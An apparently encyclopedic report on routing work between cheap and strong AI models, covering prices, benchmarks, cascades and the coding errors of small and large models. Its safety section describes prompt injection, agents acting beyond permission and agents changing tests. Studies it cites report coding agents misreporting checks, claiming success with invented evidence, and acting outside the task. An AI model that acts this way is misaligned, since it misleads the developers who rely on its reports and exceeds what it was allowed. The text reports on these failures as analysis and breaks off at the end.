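# Cheap AI models for routine work, strong models on demand: effects on safety and reliability

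## How work is divided between cheap and strong models

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text, including computer code. Their developers usually sell several models at very different prices. Anthropic, for example, charges forty times as much for the model it suggests for most work as for its cheapest one. Many organisations therefore use a tiered system, in which a small, cheap model does the routine work and a strong, expensive model handles whatever seems to need it.

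The savings are easy to calculate from a price list, but the effect on quality is harder to judge because it depends on which tasks go to the small model and whether anyone notices its mistakes. Much of the evidence comes from coding and code review (checking a proposed change to a program for mistakes before it is accepted).

### What makes a model small or strong

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the size of its current models, so for a customer "small" means cheap and fast, and "strong" means better at hard tasks. Both words are relative to the other models available at the time. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* put the new small model's coding at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4, which had been among the most capable ("frontier") models five months earlier.

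Sellers charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. The table gives prices from Anthropic's *Models overview* as of November 2026. The two price bands for Haiku come from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* documentation page.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Anthropic's speed label |
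|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 | Fastest |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $2.50 | Fastest |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | Fast |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | Moderate |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | Moderate |

The price gap is even wider at OpenAI. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI charged enterprise customers $0.10 and $0.50 for its small model, GPT-6 Luna, and $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

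Haiku's price jump at 100,000 tokens matters for coding, where a model may have to read many files before changing one. A prompt of 90,000 tokens costs 0.9 cents, and one of 110,000 tokens costs 5.5 cents. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that Luna's price rises later and by less, to $0.20 and $0.75 above 272,000 tokens. Willison also found that Haiku 5.5 splits the same long prompt into about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5, so the price of processing a given text fell about eightfold, although the list price fell tenfold.

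Independent measurements of speed and capability exist, though the clearest comparison is of models from the previous generation. In *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Luna*, by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, the small model produced 160 tokens a second and the strong one 60. On the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, the small model scored 37 and the strong one 51.

Both scores come from the models' highest effort setting. Effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and it can change the cost as much as the choice of model does. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to draw a pelican on a bicycle at each effort setting. The drawing cost 0.09 cents and took seven seconds at low effort, but cost 3.4 cents and took more than five minutes at maximum effort. A test result for a small model therefore means little without the effort setting.

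### Four arrangements, one request

Suppose an online shop shows order times in Greenwich time, and a developer asks an AI coding tool for a seemingly trivial change, to show them in the customer's local time instead. Adding a fixed number of hours will seem to work, but the times will be wrong for part of the year wherever the clocks change. If the model reads 60,000 tokens of the shop's code and writes 5,000, the job costs 0.85 cents with Haiku 5.5 and 34 cents with Opus 5.5.

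With **fixed assignment**, someone decides in advance which model does which kind of work. For example, display changes might go to the small model and payment code changes to the strong one. The rule costs nothing to run and is easy to audit, but the kind of task is only a rough guide to its difficulty. The time-zone request counts as a display change, so the small model gets it and every later request like it. Fixed assignment may not save money either. OpenAI assigns code review in its coding product, Codex, to GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model whose output tokens cost $14 per million, compared with $10 for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol.

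A **router** chooses a model for each request before any model has answered it. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes some routers that apply simple rules, based for example on the length of the text or the rarity of its words, and others that learn from past results which model is likely to get a request right. OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models, lets users set their preference between cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10. In mid-2026, OpenRouter's automatic router picked an inexpensive Google model about a third of the time and the much stronger GPT-5.5 about a tenth of the time, according to *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠* (潘), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

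The developer's message is one short sentence that looks easy, so a router that reads only the message can miss the difficulty, which lies in the calendar and the shop's code. If the router leaves the request with the small model, and the small model gets it wrong when the strong model would have got it right, this is called under-routing. Some routers under-route much more often than others.

In a **cascade**, the small model always goes first, and a check determines whether to pass the task up to the strong model, which is called escalation. The check might be a set of automatic tests, a score for the small model's confidence, or another model's assessment of the answer. The developer's tool would let Haiku write the change, run the shop's tests, and call Opus if any of them failed. If every test uses a date in January, the fixed-hours version passes and the tool doesn't call Opus. This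 is a silent error, a wrong result that no check flags.

When the strong model costs forty times as much as the cheap one, a cascade saves money at almost any escalation rate. If it escalates a share *p* of its requests, the average cost is 0.85 + 34*p* cents, which stays below the strong model's 34 cents until *p* reaches 97.5%. This leaves out the cost of the check and the delay of doing some jobs twice. So there is little financial reason to escalate sparingly, and the weak point of a cascade is more likely to be a check that misses errors. How often that happens depends on the task and the check.

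**Delegation.** The strong model can also stay in charge and delegate parts of the job to small models, known as subagents. Anthropic's product page *Claude Haiku 5.5* recommends having Fable or Opus plan the work while several copies of Haiku carry out subtasks in parallel. For the time-zone request, Opus might plan the change, then ask one subagent to find every page that shows an order time and another to edit those pages. Opus may know about clock changes but leave them out of its instructions, in which case the subagent can follow the instructions exactly and still produce the wrong result. This mistake would come from dividing the work, since either model might have avoided it working alone.

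Anthropic also sells the reverse arrangement, which it calls the "advisor strategy", in which a cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one about its plan or result. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that Sonnet 5, with Fable 5 as its adviser, scored within 10% of Fable 5's own score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, at 63% of the price. These figures come from the company selling the models, and they are for a mid-priced model rather than the smallest one.

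Moslem and Kelleher note that production systems often combine these arrangements by putting a router in front of a cascade, so that requests that look hard skip the small model.

### How the practice spread

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford University proposed an early cascade in *FrugalGPT* (2023). Their program sent a question to one model after another and used a small scoring model after each answer to determine whether to stop. *RouteLLM* (2024) instead chose between a strong and a weak model before either answered. As Moslem and Kelleher explain, its developers trained it on people's votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, and on comparisons that a language model judged. The router estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would win. However, a vote records which answer somebody preferred, which for code is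 a poor measure of whether the program works.

Most people first encountered routing in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT began to switch between models according to the complexity of the prompt. Routing boomed in 2026 because AI bills were so large. About 60% of companies in a UBS survey had begun to limit their AI spending by June, according to 赵's *瑞银发现：60%已开始控制AI支出，企业转向低成本模型与开源中国模型*. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reported that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion, and that OpenRouter had 8 million users as of May. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely listed eleven products that route requests, many of them aimed at coding, and added that the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot both have an "Auto" setting that picks the model.

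Tiered systems are clearly common and growing in use, but any firm percentage would be a guess, because none of this evidence is a direct count. OpenRouter's users can choose a model by hand, and a company can limit its spending without routing tasks between models. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on data from the monitoring company's own customers, found that about 70% of organisations use three or more models, but some of those will be using different models for unrelated products.

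The claimed savings also need careful reading. According to 潘, Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells a routing tool, reported one case in which replacing GPT-5.1 with a much smaller model cut computing costs by 97%. The figure doesn't measure errors, and the case is unlikely to be typical because Palantir chose it to illustrate its own product.

### What counts as reliable and as safe

Reliability has two parts, how often the result is right and how often errors are noticed, and a system can be better on one but worse on the other. Suppose one system gets 90 of 100 tasks right and flags none of its 10 failures, while another gets 85 right and flags 12 of its 15 failures. The second makes more mistakes, but only 3 go unnoticed, compared with 10 for the first. If a person or a strong model can repair the flagged failures at reasonable cost, the second system is the better one to rely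 on.

Safety concerns what a model does that it should not do, however competently. Four kinds of behaviour matter most in this setting:

- Harmful compliance: a user asks for something dangerous, such as a program that steals passwords, and the model provides it.
- Obeying hidden instructions: the model reads a file in which an attacker has planted a command, perhaps a comment telling AI tools to send the shop's customer list to an outside address, and carries it out. The usual name for the attack is prompt injection.
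- Acting beyond permission: the developer asked for an edit, and the model also installs the new version on the live website.
- Cheating on tasks: the model cannot make a test pass, so it changes the test.

Cheating also damages reliability, because it produces a wrong result that passes the check meant to catch it. But a model that copies customer data to an attacker may still have displayed the order times correctly, so good coding scores are no evidence that a model will keep customer data safe.

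Code review needs two further measures, because a reviewer can go wrong by raising false alarms and by missing things. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. Recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. If a change contains 10 real bugs, and a model reports 8 problems of which 6 are real, its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

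F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here comes to 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67%. The formula punishes imbalance. A model that reports only 2 problems, both real, has perfect precision and 20% recall. The ordinary average of those is 60%, but the F1 score is 33%. F1 still gives both measures equal weight, which few engineering teams would do for security bugs, where a missed one can cost far more than a false alarm.

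Recall and precision also apply to the check inside a cascade. The check's recall is the share of the small model's wrong answers that it catches. If the second system above were a small model and its check, recall would be 12 out of 15, or 80%. The check's precision is the share of the answers it sends to the strong model that are actually wrong, so when precision is low, the strong model spends much of its time on answers that were already right.

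### Compared with what

Whether a tiered system is less reliable depends on which model would otherwise do the work. In an example with invented success rates, Haiku alone handles 1,000 requests the size of the time-zone job for $8.50 and gets 800 right. Opus alone gets 920 right and costs $340. A cascade that escalates 200 of the requests from Haiku to Opus gets 880 right and costs $76.50.

Compared with using the strong model for everything, the cascade saves $263.50 but produces 40 more failures, a saving of about $6.60 per additional failure. A wrong result in a shop's code can easily cost more than that to find and repair, so on these numbers the cascade may be more expensive overall. Compared with using the small model for everything, the cascade costs $68 more and prevents 80 failures, or 85 cents per failure prevented, which looks like a bargain. The first comparison is the right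 one for an organisation that would otherwise have bought Opus for every request. The second is fair where nobody would pay for the strong model throughout, as with an automatic review of every minor change in a large company.

The comparison people most often leave out is with other uses of the same money. The cascade's $76.50 would also pay for nine attempts by Haiku at every request, Sonnet 5.5 on 450 of them, or perhaps an hour of a developer's time to add a test with a date in July. It might also pay for a strong model at a lower effort setting. In *Claude models explained*, Anthropic advises customers to start that way, because a more capable model often needs fewer steps, so it can cost less per task despite its higher price per token.

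Anthropic earns more when customers buy its expensive models, but some independent measurements support the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower than the larger Opus 4.8 and would cost more per task at its undiscounted price. Among OpenAI's models from last summer, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found the mid-sized Terra to be a poor purchase at any effort level, because some setting of the smaller Luna or the larger Sol always did better for the same money or equally well for less.

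Those results weaken the case for mid-priced models more than for the cheapest ones. In Artificial Analysis' tests, with both models at low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna cost about one cent per task and Claude Opus 5 cost $1.10, a difference far too large to make up by saving a few steps. Prices have fallen since, and each new model changes the comparison, so an organisation has to repeat it with its own tasks and the effort settings it will use.

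## Measuring how far small models trail on coding tasks

How far a small model trails depends heavily on the test. When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, it compared the model with Sonnet 5.5, which costs twenty times as much per token. Haiku scored 6 points lower on one coding benchmark and 31 points lower on another.

### The scores in late 2026

The scores below come from Anthropic, as reported in 郑佳美's *Claude Haiku 5.5 降本背后* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. The last column treats each score as the share of tasks the model got right.

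| Test | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku's failures per 100 Sonnet failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 (coding) | 46.4% | 52.1% | 112 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 39.2% | 70.6% | 207 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 72.4% | 83.9% | 171 |

In Terminal-Bench, the model works at a command line and must read files, run commands, deal with errors and change its approach when tests fail. In OSWorld, it operates a computer through the screen, and each click can change what it should do next. The reason Haiku comes so much closer to the larger models on FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, isn't clear from the scores alone. Anthropic's advice fits the Terminal-Bench result better than the FrontierCode one. The company recommends Sonnet and Opus for complex work by coding agents (models that use tools to carry out a job in many steps) and Haiku for subtasks with a clear scope.

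Haiku 5.5 is far ahead of its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, which scored 15.7% on OSWorld and almost nothing on coding, according to 量子位's *Claude新Haiku发布！暴击GPT-6 Luna，比梁文谷还便宜，OpenAI只能送重置卡挽尊* (2026). Gangwar's *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 also beat GPT-6 Luna on every benchmark Anthropic published. But Anthropic chose the benchmarks, and LeMagIT's *Claude Haiku 5.5 : Anthropic tente de rattraper OpenAI* (2026) still considers Luna better value. Luna is cheaper for prompts above 100,000 tokens, though about 90% of requests to Haiku 4.5 were shorter than that.

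On several tests, Haiku trails the strongest models by not much more than it trails Sonnet, the mid-priced model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) puts Sonnet two points below Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, and *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sonnet beat the company's flagship on one agentic coding test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 performs about as well on most work as Fable 5.1, a frontier model released a few weeks earlier. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus was ahead on agentic coding.

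The difference may be larger on FrontierCode. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported 66.2% for a system in which Opus 5.5 leads and Haiku 5.5 assists, 14 points above Sonnet alone. Some of those 14 points may come from Cognition's software rather than from Opus. Anthropic now sells Fable 5.2 at twice the price of Opus, so Haiku probably trails the current frontier by more than these figures show.

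The fullest comparison of the small models covers knowledge work rather than coding. GDPval-AA uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as analysing documents and writing up the results, and it rates models on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. The difference *d* between two ratings predicts how often the weaker side wins:

weaker side's share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Anthropic's own *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) rates Haiku 5.5 220 points below Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5 should therefore win about 22% of pairings, assuming version 2.1 keeps the standard formula.

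| Model | GDPval-AA v2.1 | Predicted wins against Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1840 | |
| Haiku 5.5 | 1620 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1437 | 9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 735 | 0.2% |

Haiku's 22% win rate measures how often its report beat Sonnet's, not how often its report was usable. When Haiku loses, both reports may be acceptable, with Sonnet's slightly better, or both may be unusable. A company that only needs an acceptable report may therefore lose less by using Haiku than the rating gap suggests.

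### Why some tests show almost no gap

Small models can look nearly as good as strong ones on older, easier tests. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) charts OpenAI's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the small GPT-5.6 Luna got 84.3% and the much more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol got 88.8%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 89 tasks, and if version 2.1 has about as many, the two models differ by only about four tasks. The mid-priced Terra scored 82.5%, slightly below Luna.

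Differences this small can come from the harness, the software that connects the model to the command line. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% in OpenAI's comparison and 82.7% with the harness Anthropic used. That 3.8-point difference is almost as large as the gap between Luna and Sol.

Tests that are too hard hide the gap as well. Sonnet 5, the predecessor of Sonnet 5.5, scored 10.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so no weaker model could have trailed it by more than about 10 points. A difference that small could make a cheap model look almost as good, even though both were failing nearly all the tasks. Sonnet 5.5 then scored 70.6% at the same price per token, which left room for a gap of 31 points.

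The same scores show how quickly a rule for assigning work can go out of date. Haiku 5.5 scored 39.2%, nearly four times Sonnet 5's score, at a twentieth of the price per token. A team that had reserved command-line work for Sonnet 5 would have had good reason to move some of it to Haiku in October, or to keep it all on Sonnet and upgrade to the new version.

Faults in a test can also change which model looks stronger. SWE-bench Pro gives a model an existing code base and a change to make, then runs tests on the result. Willison notes that Fable 5 scored 80% and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.6%, but OpenAI audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Willison suspects that Sol's low score partly explains the timing of the audit's publication. Even so, if the estimate is right, at least about 10 of Fable's 80 points came from broken tasks.

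OpenAI reported that Sol scored 53.6% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests long professional workflows in 55 fields. That was 13.1 points above Fable 5, and even the small Luna beat Fable at about a sixteenth of the cost. However, OpenAI was comparing its own models with a competitor's, and the independent Artificial Analysis index put Luna well below Claude Opus 5. A small model can therefore beat another company's frontier model on one set of tasks without being a good substitute for it on others.

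### How errors add up over a long task

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*, so a small difference in *p* can become a large difference in the chance of finishing a long task.

| Steps in the task | 99% success per step | 99.8% success per step | Gap |
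|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 45 points |
| 200 | 13% | 67% | 54 points |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 14% | 14 points |

The gap shrinks again for the longest tasks because the better model has started to fail too.

This formula also gives a rough estimate of success on short tasks from a score on long ones. If every task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 took 100 steps (an invented figure), Haiku 5.5's score would correspond to 99.07% success per step and Sonnet 5.5's to 99.65%. On ten-step jobs of the same kind, they would succeed 91% and 97% of the time, a gap of about 6 points instead of 31. That is a good reason to consider a small model for short jobs even after a poor result on long ones.

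Real agents differ from this model mainly because they can notice and repair mistakes. If a command fails, the agent sees an error message and can try something else. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs four out of five of its mistakes. Only 0.2% of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake, so it completes 82% of 100-step tasks, the same as an agent that gets 99.8% of steps right and repairs nothing. If it repairs only half of its mistakes, it completes 61%. So a small model that checks its work well can make up for being less accurate at each step.

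But some mistakes produce no error message. In the time-zone example, an agent that decides at the start to add a fixed number of hours may do every later step correctly and still deliver code that is wrong for half the year. Repairs can also introduce new mistakes, particularly if the agent misunderstood why a test failed.

The risk per step also varies between tasks. Suppose half of a team's 100-step tasks have a success rate of 99.9% per step and the other half 98.1%. The average is still 99%, but the agent completes about 53% of the tasks, compared with 37% if every step had a 99% success rate, because most of the failures fall on the hard half.

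Benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether small models trail further on longer tasks. Haiku 5.5 trails Sonnet 5.5 by 31 points on Terminal-Bench but only 12 on OSWorld, though both require long chains of actions. Luna's win over Fable 5 also came on long workflows. The tests differ in subject and difficulty too, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of length. But they suggest that length alone isn't enough reason to send a task to the strong model, especially if the small model gets clear feedback along the way.

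### Spending more on the small model

A team can use some of the money it saves to get better work out of the small model, by raising its effort setting or giving it several attempts.

Haiku 5.5 has five effort settings and uses medium by default. In Willison's pelican test, every setting above low produced a good bicycle frame. One drawing is weak evidence, but it shows how the first increase in effort can bring much of the benefit. Anthropic has published curves of cost against performance for Haiku on OSWorld, GDPval-AA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. 郑佳美 points out that extra reasoning helps more on some of these than on others. None of the three is a coding test, so a team that wants to know how much higher effort settings improve coding will have to measure it.

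At the highest effort setting, Haiku's price advantage over Opus 5.5 can disappear. Haiku wrote about 68,000 tokens for its maximum-effort drawing of a pelican, which cost 3.4 cents. Its low-effort drawing took about 1,900 tokens, which would cost 3.7 cents with Opus. If Opus could produce a good drawing in that many tokens, it would cost about the same as Haiku at maximum effort and would almost certainly finish sooner.

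Independent results for real coding tasks show that this can happen in practice. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard ran the leading models with the same harness. Google's fast, lower-priced Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 67.4% at $1.19 per test, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70.0% at $0.88. With 89 tasks, chance could easily explain the difference in scores. Flash cost more per test even though its tokens cost only about a third as much as those of Opus, so it must have used roughly four times as many. The cheapest current models would keep their price advantage even at that ratio. If Haiku 5.5 used four times as many tokens as Opus 5.5, it would still cost a tenth as much.

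A strong model at a lower effort setting is a serious alternative to a small model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort led Fable 5 by 11.4 points on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 13.1 points at its best. Its estimated cost at medium effort was about a quarter of Fable's.

More effort can make a working program fail, because Haiku's reasoning counts towards its limit on output tokens. If a developer has set the limit to fit only the expected answer, the model may use most of those tokens on reasoning and return an incomplete answer.

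If a model succeeds with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Haiku scores 39.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If that were its chance of success on every task, it would reach 63% with two attempts and 78% with three, compared with Sonnet's 70.6% for one attempt. If both models used the same number of tokens per attempt, Haiku's three attempts would cost 15% as much as Sonnet's one.

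This is too optimistic, because the same formula predicts that twenty attempts would solve practically everything. A model that doesn't understand a task will usually fail again when it retries. Suppose instead that Haiku always solves 30% of the tasks, solves another 18.4% half the time and never solves the rest. Its average on one attempt is still 39.2%, but three attempts would solve only 46% of the tasks, and no number of attempts could solve more than 48.4%. A team can check which assumption is closer to the truth by running the small model several times on the same tasks and seeing whether it fails the same ones each time.

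Somebody or something also has to pick out the right attempt. For questions with short answers, a program can take the most common answer, but two correct programs rarely look alike, so coding tools usually rely on tests. Tests let some wrong solutions through, and retrying until one passes gives these more chances to appear. If the tests accept every right solution and a share *f* of wrong ones, the proportion of accepted solutions that are right is

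*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *f* at 10% and *p* at 39.2%, about 87% of accepted solutions are right. On a hard task where *p* is only 5%, the figure is 34%, so a solution that passes is probably wrong. More attempts raise the chance that some solution passes but don't change these proportions. Retrying is therefore most likely to turn visible failures into undetected errors on the hardest tasks.

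Repeated attempts work best when the small model sometimes succeeds and the tests are strict. When the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or the tests miss the relevant mistake, the money is better spent on a stronger model or better tests.

### Why an average can't identify routine work

Even an accurate benchmark leaves out something a tiered system needs, which is whether the two models fail on the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Haiku 5.5 got 39.2% right and Sonnet 5.5 got 70.6%. Those averages are compatible with two extremes:

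- Sonnet solves everything that Haiku solves, plus another 31.4% of the tasks. Choosing the right model for each task can then save money but can never beat Sonnet's score.
- Haiku solves all of the 29.4% of tasks that Sonnet fails. Only 9.8% of the tasks are then within reach of both models, and a perfect choice for each task would give a score of 100%.

The truth is probably much closer to the first, since a task that a strong model fails is usually hard for a weak one too. But the share of tasks at risk of under-routing, those that only Sonnet gets right, could be anywhere from 31.4% to 60.8%. Calculating the exact share requires each model's result on each task.

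A company's own work may also be very different from the benchmark. 郑佳美 reports that Haiku 5.5 averaged 92.8% over three runs when the software company HubSpot tested it in a simulated customer-records system. AlphaSense, which sells market research tools, ran 400 tests of answering questions about documents, and Haiku scored 0.84, up from 0.76 for the previous version. The companies used different tasks and scoring methods, so the scores can't show which work is harder, but nobody could have predicted them from a score of 39.2% on Terminal-Bench.

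Within one company, the average can hide where the failures are. Suppose a team has 1,000 coding requests, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard, and that the models have these invented success rates:

| | Easy requests (900) | Hard requests (100) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 98% | 40% | 922 |
| Strong model | 99% | 70% | 961 |
| Small for easy, strong for hard | 98% | 70% | 952 |

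The average gap between the models is only 3.9 points, but 30 of the strong model's 39 extra successes come from the 100 hard requests. Sending only those requests to the strong model gives the team most of the benefit for a small part of the cost. Sending 100 random requests instead would add about 4 successes rather than 30. But hard requests, such as the time-zone change, aren't labeled as hard when they arrive.

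## Comparing the coding errors of small and large models

A tiered system can repair only the errors it detects, so it matters whether small models make different mistakes from large ones or only more of them. Studies from 2026 suggest that the smallest models make many basic mistakes that larger ones largely avoid, but that models of all sizes otherwise fail in broadly similar ways, mostly by writing programs that run but give the wrong answer.

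### Programs that don't compile or that crash

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) analyses 86,726 faulty programs that seven models wrote in C, C++, Java and Rust to solve 1,651 programming-contest problems. Some of the programs crashed. The others failed to compile, meaning they broke the language's rules and the compiler would not translate them into a form the computer can run. Four of the models had between 7 and 16 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and one had 120 billion. The other two, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were inexpensive commercial models.

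Two experts labelled 600 of the errors by hand, and GPT-4.1-mini then labelled the whole collection. Its labels matched the experts' exactly on 81% to 91% of the hand-labelled examples, depending on the language and on whether the error was a compilation failure or a crash.

The table shows the C++ compilation errors of six of the models, which all attempted the same problems. A missing import means the program uses a standard library without loading it.

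| Model | All errors | Missing imports | Mismatched types | Undefined functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2,486 | 1,331 | 569 | 199 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1,211 | 620 | 270 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 970 | 542 | 227 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 571 | 532 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 347 | 198 | 49 | 17 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 102 | 1 | 30 | 3 |

The three Qwen models differ much more in the number of errors than in the kind. The Qwen coding model with 14 billion parameters made a fifth fewer errors than the one with 7 billion, but missing imports made up just over half of each model's errors. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that different sizes of the same model tend to produce distinct types of bug, which was not the case for these two. Only GPT-oss, the largest model of known size, almost never left out imports.

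Crashes varied more. In Java, the 7-billion-parameter model had 297 crashes from mishandled input, and GPT-4.1-mini had only 79. But GPT-4.1-mini had more crashes from recursion (103, compared with 72), in which a function keeps calling itself until the program runs out of memory for those calls. According to Nogueira and colleagues, this is partly because a program has to get past the simpler errors before it can fail this way.

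The same effect may explain a result from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming the server side of websites and apps. The small Qwen3-8B made 76 errors involving missing file paths, four times as many as GPT-5, while logic errors were more prominent in larger models' failures. A model that can't find the right file never gets as far as writing faulty logic, so a low count of logic errors is poor evidence of how well it reasons.

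The researchers also showed the models their error messages and gave them up to two more attempts. Of the programs with a missing import, 12% ended up passing every test, 20% still had the error, and 68% compiled but failed their tests. Mismatched types were harder to repair, with 8% fully fixed and 34% unchanged. Crashes were even harder. About two-thirds of those programs still failed to compile or run, and fewer than one in ten passed every test. Retrying only until a program compiles therefore leaves many failures undetected.

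These numbers are a poor guide to how often a current small model makes such errors. All seven models are old, and they could not run their programs while writing them, as a coding agent normally can. The study also left out programs that ran but printed the wrong answer, because judging those requires knowing what the program was meant to do.

### Programs that run but give the wrong answer

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on contest problems in twelve programming languages. Wrong answers were the most common failure for every model. Empty programs and trivial syntax errors came mostly from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and were nearly absent in models above 30 billion. Otherwise, the mix of errors was similar across models and depended heavily on the language. Compilation errors, for example, were much more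 common in C++ and Rust than in Python.

This is the best evidence that small models mostly make the same kinds of errors as large ones, but more often. However, "wrong answer" is a broad label. It would cover both a small model's program that solves the wrong problem and a large model's program that misses a rare case.

The extra errors are also more common on harder exercises. *CodeEval* (Brahman and Mahoor, 2026) tested models on 602 Python exercises at three levels. On beginner exercises, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B scored 89.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 93.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. On advanced exercises, Qwen3-4B scored 58.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 82.8%.

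The programming language can affect whether anyone notices a wrong answer. When a calculation produces a number too large for the space allotted to it, Rust stops the program if overflow checks are on, as they are by default during development. Programs in C, C++ and Java typically continue with a wrong number. Nogueira and colleagues counted 2,508 of these overflow crashes in Rust, 44% of all Rust crashes, but only 220 in Java, 145 in C and 62 in C++. The models probably made the same arithmetic mistakes in the other languages, where most went unnoticed. Adding overflow checks is an easy way to expose these errors, whichever model writes the code.

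### What goes wrong in agent work

An agent can fail in more ways than a model that writes a single program, since it also has to find the right files, follow instructions and report what it did. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, gave 100 real bug reports to three small models that companies can run on their own hardware. Each model tried every bug with six different harnesses. Of the 1,800 attempts, 1,100 failed:

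- In 35%, the agent got stuck in a loop or used up its budget.
- In 33%, it edited at least one of the right files but produced a wrong or incomplete fix.
- In 13%, it finished without checking its work properly, and sometimes ignored or misreported a failed check.
- In 12%, it edited none of the files that needed changing.
- In 7.5%, the exchange between the model and the harness broke down.

The shares are approximate because the two Claude models that labelled the failures disagreed on 29% of them before a further review settled the labels.

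The harness strongly affected how a model failed. Loops and exhausted budgets accounted for 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures with one harness and 32% with another. A team therefore can't assume that a small model will fail in the team's coding tool the way it failed in a published test.

Large models have many of the same weaknesses. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks by seven large models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. People checked every failure label. In 31% of the failures, the decisive mistake was acting on an unchecked assumption, and in 15% it was ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement. A lack of knowledge accounted for 24%.

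In one case, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to save the work to the project. Across all the failures, the decisive mistake typically came at about step 7 and the first visible sign of it at about step 16.

In 26% of the failed attempts, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with invented evidence, usually after the attempt could no longer succeed. False reports are particularly dangerous when a strong model delegates work, because it may receive only the subagent's report and not the work itself.

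Developers also meet these problems in everyday use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. Some episodes involved more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
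| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Did something outside the task | 10% |

Faulty code ranks only fourth among developers' complaints, so a benchmark that only runs tests will miss much of what annoys them. The true shares may differ because the study could count only problems that a developer noticed and complained about. Complaints became less frequent over time, but violated instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them.

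This evidence doesn't show whether current small models make these errors more often than current large ones. The study of small models used different tasks and categories from the study of large ones, and most of the developers' logs don't record which model was used. It is reasonable to expect a weaker model to misread more requests, but a team should measure whether it does.

### How errors come to light

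For a tiered system, it is useful to sort errors by who or what is likely to find them:

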